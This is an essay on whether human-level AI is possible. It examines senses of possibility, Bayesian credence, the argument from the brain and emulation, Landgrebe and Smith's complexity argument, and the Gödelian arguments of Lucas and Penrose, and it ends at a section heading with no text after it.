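# Can reasoning alone show whether human-level AI is possible? Argument, precedent, intuition and conviction in forecasts of feasibility

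## What the question asks

Human-level artificial intelligence is a machine that can do the intellectual work people can do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People were arguing about whether anyone could build such a machine before they had a suitable computer to try it on, and for decades both sides had little except reasoning to rely on. Supporters pointed to the human brain, or to inventions such as the aeroplane that eminent scientists had called impossible. Opponents offered proofs from mathematical logic and analyses of what thinking involves.

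Much of the modern debate goes back to the English mathematician Alan Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing answered a series of objections, from the claim that thinking belongs to the immortal soul to an argument from a theorem in logic. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), the computer scientist William Rapaport was still defending the affirmative, but cautiously. He argued that nobody currently knows of a logical or mathematical reason why AI should fail, which is a weaker claim than that it will succeed. Part of the question has already been tested in practice, since today's AI systems do a good deal of the work that human-level AI would have to do.

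Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. "AI" may or may not include a mind that feels something, and "possible" has at least four relevant meanings.

### What the machine has to do

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. Typing hides looks and voices, because Turing saw no more reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

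The obvious objection is that a machine might play the game well without being conscious. Geoffrey Jefferson had raised it in a lecture the year before, when he said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man, and that people ordinarily avoid the difficulty through a polite convention that everyone thinks. He granted that consciousness was mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

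The philosopher John Searle later argued that a computer could reproduce human behaviour without having a mind or understanding anything. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but he also shows that we can avoid settling the matter by measuring intelligence wholly by a system's output. Machines with human-level output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Rapaport gives the example of a computer that composes in the style of Bach. It does not merely simulate writing music, because it produces a piece of music, good or bad. The question of feasibility concerns work of this sort, not whether the machine is conscious or resembles a brain.

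Consciousness is still relevant to the question in one way. Someone might hold that certain kinds of work require it, so that an unconscious machine would fail at them, and that is a claim about capability.

"Human-level" can also refer to different levels of ability. Chalmers's standard is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "The intellectual work people can do" is a higher standard if it includes the work of surgeons and number theorists, which the average human cannot do. A machine could meet the first standard without meeting the second, and some disputes about whether AI has "arrived" are only about which standard to use.

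### Four senses of "possible"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences that each rule something out, and each is true for a different kind of reason. Nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can outrun light, because of a law of nature. You cannot castle in chess when your king is in check, because the rules forbid it. Someone who says that AI is possible may be making any of four claims:

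1. **Logical.** The idea of such a machine contains no contradiction.
2. **Physical.** No law of nature rules it out.
3. **With known means.** People could build it with the techniques they already have.
4. **By a given date.** People could build it by, say, 2040.

A trip from London to New York, about 5,600 kilometres, can be possible in one of these senses but not in the next. Making it in a hundredth of a second involves no contradiction, and a novelist could describe it, but it is physically impossible because light needs nearly twice that long. An aeroplane could make the trip in an hour without breaking any law of nature, since a spacecraft in low orbit covers the distance in about twelve minutes, but nobody has built an aeroplane that can do it. We know how to make the trip in three and a half hours, because Concorde did so routinely until 2003, but no airline could restart the service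 by next month.

Each of the four claims implies the weaker ones, but not the stronger ones. A working machine in 2040 would prove all four, and a contradiction in the idea of such a machine would refute all four. If 2040 passes without the machine, the forecast will be wrong, but the other three claims will be unaffected. Turing kept the claims apart with some care. His main question was whether there are "imaginable" computers that would do well at his game, and he said that he was not asking about the computers then available. He separately forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Chalmers makes a similar division, defending the arrival of human-level AI "within centuries" but adding that he would be surprised to see it within three decades of 2010.

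Others mixed these senses. In 1955 four researchers proposed a summer of work on AI at Dartmouth College. *AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013) quotes the opening of their proposal, in which they conjectured that a machine could "in principle" simulate every feature of intelligence. Two sentences later they expected ten people to make a significant advance on one or more of the hard problems in two months. No argument leads from the conjecture about what is possible at all to the expectation about one summer.

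One complication is the amount of computation required. Mathematically, a perfect way to play chess exists, and a computer could in principle find it by listing every move and every reply. But Rapaport points out that the full list would take more space and time than the universe has. Problems like this are *intractable*: they can be solved in principle, but the resources needed grow too fast for any real computer. He suspects that human-level cognition is at least as complex as chess, in which case a complete theory of it might never yield a working program. The worry is fair, but chess also gives a reason to doubt it, because computers play extremely well by settling for good moves instead of perfect ones. People settle too, so human-level AI would not need perfect solutions.

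The answer also depends on how one describes the feat. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Possibility and Necessity* (2018) gives the example of Mary, for whom jumping to the moon is physically impossible. Yet twelve people have walked there. An argument that rules out one method, such as jumping or a particular style of programming, does not show that the result is impossible.

### What reasoning can supply

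We can also ask how anyone could find out which of these claims are true. Philosophers call a claim *a priori* when reasoning alone can establish it, with no experience beyond what it takes to understand the words. An example is the claim that all bachelors are unmarried. The claim that it is raining is *empirical*, because someone has to look to find out whether it is true.

Claims that reasoning alone can establish are easy to confuse with claims that need observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* compares "2 + 2 = 4" with the claim that adding two quarts of any liquid to two quarts of any other makes four quarts. The second claim resembles the first, but it is false because alcohol and water mix to a little less than the sum of their volumes, which arithmetic could not have revealed.

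Most claims about feasibility depend on both reasoning and evidence. In the earlier example, nobody can make the trip in a hundredth of a second because nothing travels faster than light, and light takes longer than that to cover the distance. Anyone can check that this deduction is valid without doing an experiment, but both premises came from measurement. If the speed of light had turned out to be ten times greater, the deduction would still have been valid, but it would not have ruled out the trip because the second premise would have been false.

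Arguments both for and against human-level AI can depend on observation. Chalmers argues for human-level AI from the premise that the human brain is a machine, which he supports with evidence from biology and physics. Turing noticed that people who said "a machine will never do X" usually offered no support. He guessed that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. From this small sample, they had concluded that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to the belief of most English children that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

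Even the purely a priori part can go wrong. Kant thought reason alone could show that every event has a cause, but many physicists now believe that some subatomic events are random. A mathematician who has worked carefully through a proof can still lose her right to rely on it if she learns, say from other experts or her own record of errors, that it is probably mistaken. So even when an argument is a proof, one still has to ask how often proofs of that kind turn out to be correct.

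The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that some necessary truths can be discovered only through observation. Gold has atomic number 79, and on his view nothing with a different atomic number could have been gold, but it took laboratory work to discover that number. If something about the nature of minds makes a thinking machine impossible, it could be a fact of this kind, in which case reasoning alone would never reveal it.

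### How strongly to believe it

The premises are uncertain, and we can describe how uncertain with a *credence*, which is the strength of someone's belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80 per cent confident has a credence of 0.8. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half".

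Bayes's rule tells a person how to change a credence when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose an engineer is 50 per cent confident that a new bridge design is sound. She runs a test that sound designs pass 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 30 per cent of the time, and the bridge passes. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and her credence rises to 75 per cent. A colleague who began at 10 per cent (odds of 1:9) sees the same result and ends at 3:9, or 25 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly. They still disagree because they started with different credences,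 and philosophers have not settled whether there is a correct credence to start with.

Under the rule, evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. A scientist's statement that AI is impossible is evidence for that claim only if scientists are more likely to say this when AI is impossible than when it is possible.

When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. A second test as good as the engineer's first would raise her odds to 9:1, or 90 per cent, but a second report of the same test would add nothing. Similarly, ten experts who all learned their opinion from one teacher are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

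Turing used the rule to break codes. In his wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, released online in 2015, he imagines three intercepted messages that all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, which could be a rule of the cipher or a coincidence. Before looking at the messages, he puts the chance of such a rule at about one in five million, and he admits that part of this figure is "a complete guess". Three random messages would all show that pair only about once in 309 million tries, so the odds are roughly 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. He then warns that the argument is partly fallacious because it considers only two explanations when there are endless others, such as the cipher following the rule on that day only.

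A wild initial guess did little harm there because the evidence was overwhelming. Arguments about the feasibility of AI rarely have likelihood ratios in the hundreds of millions, or ratios that anyone can calculate, so the initial guess matters far more.

The conclusion of a valid argument deserves at least as much confidence as its premises taken together. If someone's credence in each of three independent premises is 90 per cent, their credence in all three should be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. A person can therefore find every premise convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

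In practice, few people reach a view on AI by calculation. Armstrong and colleagues observe that many experts' predictions are not logically complete and rely on the expert's judgement to fill the gaps. That judgement is an *intuition* when the expert can't state the steps behind it. A person has *conviction* when they are more firmly committed to acting on a claim than the evidence they could share with others supports. For example, if two inventors have read the same papers and both give a flying machine a one-in-five chance of working, but one gives up her job to build it, she is acting on conviction.

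## The argument that brains show it can be done

The best-known argument that human-level AI is possible starts from the fact that human-level intelligence already exists. A human brain is about 1.4 kilograms of matter running on roughly 20 watts, and it can write sonnets and prove theorems. If nature produced something that can do this, it should be possible to build a machine that can too. This is an *existence argument*, and people used the example of birds to make the same argument about flying machines.

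In this short form the argument has a gap. Nobody designed the brain, and it may not work like a computer, so a critic can accept that a lump of matter thinks and still deny that people could build a machine that does. Supporters usually fill the gap with a claim about simulation:

1. The brain is a physical system. (Empirical.)
2. A computer can simulate any physical system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. (Empirical.)
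3. A computer that reproduced the brain's behaviour would do the intellectual work that the brain does. (Logical, if output is the measure of intelligence.)
4. Therefore a machine that does human-level work is possible.

If the three premises are true, such a machine is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature rules it out.

Chalmers defends a bolder version that he calls the emulation argument, where "emulation" means close simulation. His premises are that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it there will be AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. His second premise makes this version a forecast. Someone could agree that a computer could simulate a brain and still doubt that people will ever learn enough about brains to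 program the simulation.

### What the premises rest on

When Chalmers calls the brain a machine, he means a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be such a machine, and he sees no reason to make the brain an exception. The main way to reject the premise is to hold that a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain and changes what the body does. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence for such interventions. Even if they happen, he thinks a machine might be able to reproduce their effects. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

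The second premise is more ambitious. Its best-known defence is *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, by the physicist David Deutsch (1985). Deutsch began with the 1936 conjecture of Turing and the logician Alonzo Church that one simple kind of idealised computer, now known as a Turing machine, can carry out anything that people would naturally call a computation. He turned this into the physical claim that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including anything that someone could experiment on. By his definition, a simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the original. Deutsch's conjecture is now known as the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*.

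Deutsch argued that the principle is empirical, although it looks like mathematics. Even a pocket calculator is possible only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that behave like addition and multiplication. Logic does not guarantee that such objects can exist. Under different laws, people might have been able to define addition but never carry it out.

No single experiment could refute the principle, because a failure to simulate some object might only mean that nobody had found the right program. Deutsch compared it to the conservation of energy, which physicists also test indirectly, by checking whether their best-tested theories are compatible with it. If a theory passed its own tests but contradicted the principle, they would give up the principle.

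If classical physics were true, Turing machines would not satisfy the principle. A pendulum in Newton's physics can be at any point along a continuous arc, while the possible inputs to a Turing machine can be numbered in a list, and even an infinite list cannot include every point on the arc. A Turing machine can therefore approximate the pendulum more and more closely but never match it perfectly. But classical physics is false, and Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that, as far as physicists understood nature's forces, could perfectly simulate every real finite system.

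However, the argument from the brain can work with an imperfect simulation. Chalmers asks only for one detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Molecules in a warm brain constantly move at random, so a person's ability to do long division can hardly depend on the exact position of every atom. If it depends only on how neurons fire and how the connections between them change, a much coarser simulation would be enough, though how coarse is a question for neuroscience.

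A brain simulation might also be possible in principle but intractable. The principle sets no limit on time or memory, and simulating a brain atom by atom could take more of both than anyone will ever have. The brain does its work in real time on 20 watts, so not every device needs vast resources to do that work. A digital computer still could, if it had to calculate some physical process that simply happens in the brain.

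In that case engineers might build a machine that uses the same process. Chalmers points out that human-level AI does not have to be a computer program. So the second premise could be false and the conclusion still true. To refute the conclusion, a critic would have to show that people cannot build *any* artefact that does what a brain does.

If intelligence is measured by output, the third premise is true almost by definition. A simulated brain would still need something like eyes and hands, or at least a keyboard. It could also do only the work that the person it copied could do, so a simulation would have to copy a surgeon's brain to perform surgery.

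### The argument from complex systems

Some critics accept that the brain is physical and still think that human-level AI is impossible. The most thorough are Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, say that it is impossible for mathematical reasons, and their core argument has not changed since the book's first edition in 2022. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer objections. In outline it is:

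1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of that system.
2. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. A mechanical watch has many parts, but its maker can predict its behaviour from equations, so it is what they call a logic system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) goes through the seven marks of complexity in their book. A complex system gains and loses elements over time, and its elements play different roles that can change. Several physical forces act on it at once. Energy from outside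 keeps it from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and small differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. It is also "non-ergodic", a term explained below.

The weather has most of these features. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue that a machine could at best emulate a mind partially, in the way that a forecast partially emulates the weather.

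The formal core of the argument is *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over time in one history equals the average across all possible histories. Rolling a fair die is ergodic: someone who rolls it 10,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who roll it once each. For a quantity X that varies over time, the condition is

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the long-run average in a single history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. A process is non-ergodic if the two differ, or if the long-run average never settles.

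Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble taken from Ole Peters, who writes about ergodicity in economics. In each round, the toss of a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5 per cent a round. But over a long game a player gets about as many good tosses as bad ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is the square root of that, about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5 per cent.

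Suppose each player starts with £100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about £13,150, while a player with 50 good tosses and 50 bad ones has 52 pence. A few enormous winnings account for nearly all of the average.

Landgrebe and Smith think that non-ergodicity defeats machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of n examples:

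average error = (1/n) × (error on example 1 + … + error on example n)

Its designers want this figure to predict the error on new cases. Statistical theory gives them grounds to expect this if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples, but in a non-ergodic process they may not. A program that learned to price houses during a boom, for instance, may price them badly in a crash. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are always non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour could ever be adequate.

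### Their replies to the argument from the brain

One reply uses a theorem about neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units with adjustable connections. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, proved that such networks are *universal approximators*. Even a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs, if it has enough units. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network comes very close to it.

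Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but point out three limits. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. It covers fixed functions over a bounded range, whereas complex systems are open and keep changing. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate. The first limit is real, so nobody can deduce from the theorem alone that a working machine can be built. The third is less serious than it looks, because a function can take a person's past as part of its input and so give different responses to the same question at different times.

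They also raise three objections to the argument from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The first is that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that modern physics offers only incomplete models of nature, suited mostly to artificial or idealised settings. Deutsch would agree that nobody has proved the principle, since he presented it as an empirical claim. The objection is a reason to be less than certain of premise 2, but it would be stronger if the argument needed a perfect simulation.

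Their second objection is better. In quantum theory, calculating how a closed system will change requires knowing its starting state and its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for its energy. The state after a time t is e^(−iHt/ħ) applied to the starting state, where H is the Hamiltonian and ħ is a constant of nature. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain these details for a brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They do not claim that the calculation would be impossible if the details were known.

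This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to copy a particular brain particle by particle. But it concerns what people can find out, and the numbered argument's conclusion was only that no law of nature forbids the machine. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can get the models in practice, but they say that simulation in principle is compatible with their view. As strict materialists, they do not suggest that the mind contains anything nonphysical.

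Their third objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a model that predicts an open environment. This is true, but the same is true of a living mathematician, who does mathematics anyway. An exact simulation of her, connected to a keyboard, would do it too. So if an exact simulation is granted, the objection does not show that a machine could not do the work.

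### Does the machine need a model of the mind?

The gamble weakens the argument it illustrates, because it is non-ergodic and still easy to model. The paragraph that described it was an exact mathematical model of it. A short program can simulate it, and anyone can calculate the chance of every result after any number of rounds.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this. They write that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", where the regular patterns are missing. They are right that one easy case does not make the hard cases easy. However, the gamble is easy to model because its rules are known and never change. A brain or an economy must then be hard to model because its rules are unknown or changing. That claim needs a separate argument, since it does not follow from the definition of ergodicity.

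Their argument about learning has a similar gap. A learning program loses its guarantee when the future differs from the past, but that does not mean it will fail. People have no guarantee either, and they often do badly when circumstances change. Like people, a machine could keep learning as its circumstances changed.

Simon distinguishes two senses in which humans might cope with complex systems. The first is doing as well as someone with adequate models of those systems would do. People don't cope in this sense, since nobody can say, for example, whether it will be raining on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now. Instead, they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella and hope for the best. The second sense is muddling through like this, with rules of thumb that mostly work. That doesn't require adequate models, and nobody has shown that a computer couldn't do it too.

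He also distinguishes predicting a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Forecasters can't tell far in advance exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, it may be possible to build a program with human-level intelligence even if no program could make every choice Simon himself would make. His other example is the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people used to make music even though it could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

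This distinction matters because the book's first edition claims that "the only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport (2024), who works at the same university as Smith, quotes this claim in his review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, and denies that such emulation is the usual goal of AI. Two programs can produce the same sorted list by quite different methods. People differ in ability, and in Rapaport's view a machine only has to come within the human range, by any method. He applies the same standard to the book's demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and he thinks what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

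Against the suggestion that a partial model would be enough, Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour depends on the entire system, citing the effects of brain disease and intoxication. They have also denied ever asking for perfection. In their view, people cannot model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that meets a new situation while looking for food and masters it without trial and error.

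The evidence from disease is weak, because it shows only that damage to a brain impairs that brain. Similarly, removing a gear stops a mechanical clock, even though a digital clock keeps time without gears. The parrot is a better example, because nobody has a full theory of how it manages to be so resourceful. It is still an open question whether building something equally resourceful requires such a theory.

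Evolution is a reason to doubt that producing intelligence requires a mathematical model of the brain. Chalmers's second argument for human-level AI, separate from emulation, is that evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Evolution had no mathematical model of the brain. Similarly, engineers train a language model without writing down how language works. They set up a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the output fits the examples. Landgrebe and Smith call the result "implicit" mathematics. That is a reasonable name, but by using it they concede that a computer can run a model that no person constructed.

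They reply that a program remains a logic system however it came about. In the short proof that Simon quotes from their book, anything a computer runs is built up from a few basic functions, so it is always a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex system. Simon thinks this proves too much, because a system with simple parts and exact rules can still behave in complex ways. His example is the game of life, in which each square on a grid is on or off and a simple rule about its eight neighbours decides its state at the next step. To find out what a large pattern will do, one still has to run it.

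The evolutionary argument has its own weaknesses. Chalmers notes that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. It also took billions of years and a whole planet. Evolution is good evidence that a mind can arise without a model of it, but much weaker evidence that people have the time and computing power to repeat the process.

As quoted by Rapaport, the book also claimed that people could not even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation taken as a whole. ChatGPT came out a few months after the first edition. Rapaport thinks that it arguably gives appropriate responses, although he agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that it does not understand them. Only the responses matter to the question of feasibility. Landgrebe and Smith reply that language models are partial models that reproduce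 patterns in their training data, and they dispute the test scores that suggest otherwise.

### Unknown or impossible

Rapaport's most important criticism is about the word "cannot". He separates two claims:

- **Epistemic Cannot:** there are no currently known mathematical methods for modelling complex systems.
- **Logical Cannot:** there could not be any such methods.

Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but Rapaport says their evidence supports only the first. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof covers all future programs because it derives a contradiction from the assumption that one of them succeeds. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey the known methods and find each one inadequate, without deriving such a contradiction. They also sometimes hedge their conclusion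 with phrases like "any existing form of mathematics".

They also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. Well-established laws of physics rule that machine out, but in Rapaport's view the difficulty of modelling a brain is not an impossibility of this kind. Engineers often build things whose workings they cannot fully analyse, including steam engines, which the book itself gives as an example of such systems.

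In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe did not expect one. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the view that none will come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He compares the whole argument to a proof that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

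The comparison is a little unfair, since Landgrebe and Smith do discuss other routes and reject them. But Rapaport is right about the logic. A survey of known methods can't justify certainty about methods nobody has thought of. It can justify pessimism about the known methods, and the more varied they are, the more pessimism it justifies about the next one.

### Which kind of possibility

The existence of brains shows that human-level AI is possible in the logical sense, because nothing that exists can involve a contradiction. The argument that it is physically possible also assumes that the brain is physical. If it is, the laws of nature allow a physical thing to do human intellectual work, and no known law would prevent things that people make from doing it too. The evidence that the brain is physical is strong, so the conclusion deserves high credence. Landgrebe and Smith's arguments barely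 affect it, because they are about what people can model.

The existence of brains is much weaker evidence about whether people could build the machine with known means, or by a given date. Similarly, the Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, and physicists had worked out the main reactions involved by the end of the 1930s, but decades of work have not yet produced a commercial fusion power station. Chalmers needed an additional premise about the progress of science and technology to reach his forecast of "within centuries", and he acknowledged in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. The existence of brains also doesn't rule out the possibility that people will never find a method, even though no law of nature prevents it. That possibility is the most that Landgrebe and Smith's evidence could support.

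## Claimed mathematical proofs that it cannot be done

Mathematicians can prove that some things are impossible, such as squaring the circle with ruler and compass. A similar proof about human-level AI would settle whether it is possible, which Landgrebe and Smith's survey of known methods could not do. The proof would have to define exactly what it rules out, because nobody can prove a theorem about "thinking" until someone has defined thinking mathematically. We would also need a good reason to believe that the mathematical objects in the proof correspond to real machines and real people.

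Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem has both. The problem is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone has written a program H that always gives the right answer, for every program and every input. It would then be easy to write another program, D, that works like this:

1. D takes the text of any program P.
2. It uses H to find out whether P would stop if someone ran it with its own text as the input.
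3. If the answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Strictly, this is a proof about Turing machines. It extends to real programs through Church and Turing's conjecture that a Turing machine can carry out any computation. The conjecture is unproven, but nobody has found a counterexample in ninety years.

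The result rules out only a program that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A program could still be right about most of them and give up on the rest, and programmers use such tools. The result also doesn't show that people are any better at the task. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem will never stop, but it took mathematicians more than 350 years to find that out.

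### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that minds can do something machines can't uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Turing discussed a version of the argument in 1950, and the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas set it out in full in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). The physicist Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

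Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, or axioms, and rules for deriving further formulae from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation. For any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a formula that amounts to "This formula cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove the formula, it could also prove that the formula is provable, which is the formula's negation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove the formula, which makes the formula true.

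Lucas's argument is:

1. Every machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel formula that the machine can't produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this formula is true.
4. So for every such machine, there is a truth that a mind can produce and the machine can't.
5. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

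The argument's first step links machines to formal systems. Lucas pointed out that a machine has only a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Someone with enough paper could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, and a record of the machine's work would then be a proof in the resulting system.

Lucas argued that giving the machine the missing formula as an extra axiom produces a different machine, which has a Gödel formula of its own. Even a machine that keeps adding its own Gödel formulae for ever has to follow some finite rule, and the enlarged system still has a formula it can't prove. Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time, and that a cleverer machine may always exist. Lucas answered by comparing the dispute to a game in which his opponent moves first by naming a single machine that can do everything a mind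 can. Lucas then produces that machine's formula, and it doesn't help his opponent that some other machine could have produced it too.

Lucas could have based his argument on the halting problem instead of Gödel's theorem. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) acknowledged that Turing's theorem is much easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but he felt that Gödel's theorem gave him something more because it raises the question of truth. A person can apparently see that the Gödel formula is true even though the machine can't prove it, whereas nobody can simply see whether an arbitrary program stops.

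In a reply titled *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley doubted that a "logical conjuring-trick" could settle such an issue. Whiteley's counterexample was a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and nobody would conclude from this that he has a different kind of mind from the rest of us.

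### Whether people know that they are consistent

The weakest step is the third. Gödel proved only that if the system is consistent, its formula is true, and a machine can prove that too. To assert the formula itself, a person must know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if the mathematician were a machine, she could not prove her own consistency either. Lucas credits this objection to the logician Hartley Rogers.

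Finding out whether a system is consistent is generally very hard. A program could work through everything the system can prove and stop if it finds a contradiction. The system is consistent only if that program never stops, so anyone who could always recognise a consistent system would have solved the halting problem, which people show no sign of being able to do.

Lucas had an answer to this. His opponent claims that the machine is equivalent to a human mind, so the machine must be consistent if human minds are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him that human beings might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove that 2 + 2 = 5. He argued that people are different because they contradict themselves by mistake and take something back when they notice. He thought people could reasonably assert their own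 consistency on informal grounds, and that they had to assume it for thought to be possible at all.

But people can resolve to be consistent without knowing whether they have succeeded. Gottlob Frege was an exceptionally careful logician, yet in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that the system on which he had tried to found arithmetic was inconsistent. Engineers could also build a machine that, like a person, drops one of its assumptions whenever it finds a contradiction. If people may assert their own consistency on informal grounds, it is hard to see why the machine could not.

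Lucas believed that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a self-correcting machine, but his own footnote gives a reason to doubt this. He writes that it is enough for his purposes if the formulae the machine adds are "recursively enumerable", meaning that some program could list all of them and nothing else. A program could list every formula that a self-correcting machine *ever* accepts, but it might not be able to list just those the machine never takes back, because there may be no way to tell which ones it will take back later. Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold both analysed such procedures in 1965. So Gödel's theorem may not apply to the formulae a self-correcting machine finally settles on, and by Lucas's own account people correct themselves in much this way.

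Penrose agreed that mathematicians make mistakes, but he thought that they could put them right, so he restricted his argument to what they can establish beyond doubt. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he gave a new version that was meant to answer the objection about consistency:

1. Suppose I know that the mathematics I can establish beyond doubt is exactly what some formal system F can prove.
2. What I establish beyond doubt is true, so F proves only truths.
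3. If I add to F the assumption that I am F, the enlarged system also proves only truths.
4. So the Gödel formula of the enlarged system is true, and I have just established it.
5. But the enlarged system can't prove that formula, although it should be able to prove everything I can establish on the assumption that I am F.

The contradiction is supposed to show that the mathematician is not F. Chalmers objected in 1995 that it comes from the second step, not from supposing that the mathematician is a machine. Suppose, in a simpler case, that a mathematician is certain that all her certainties are true, and considers the sentence "I am not certain of this sentence". If she were certain of it, it would be false, which she is certain can't happen. She concludes that she isn't certain of it, and therefore that it is true. But now she has proved it, so she is certain of it after all. This contradiction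 arises without assuming that she is a machine. Complete certainty about one's own reliability causes this problem for any reasoner who can think about it, so Penrose's contradiction isn't a good reason to reject the idea that people are machines.

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that people could never solve. He preferred the first option but didn't think his theorem proved it.

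### What Lucas's argument would rule out

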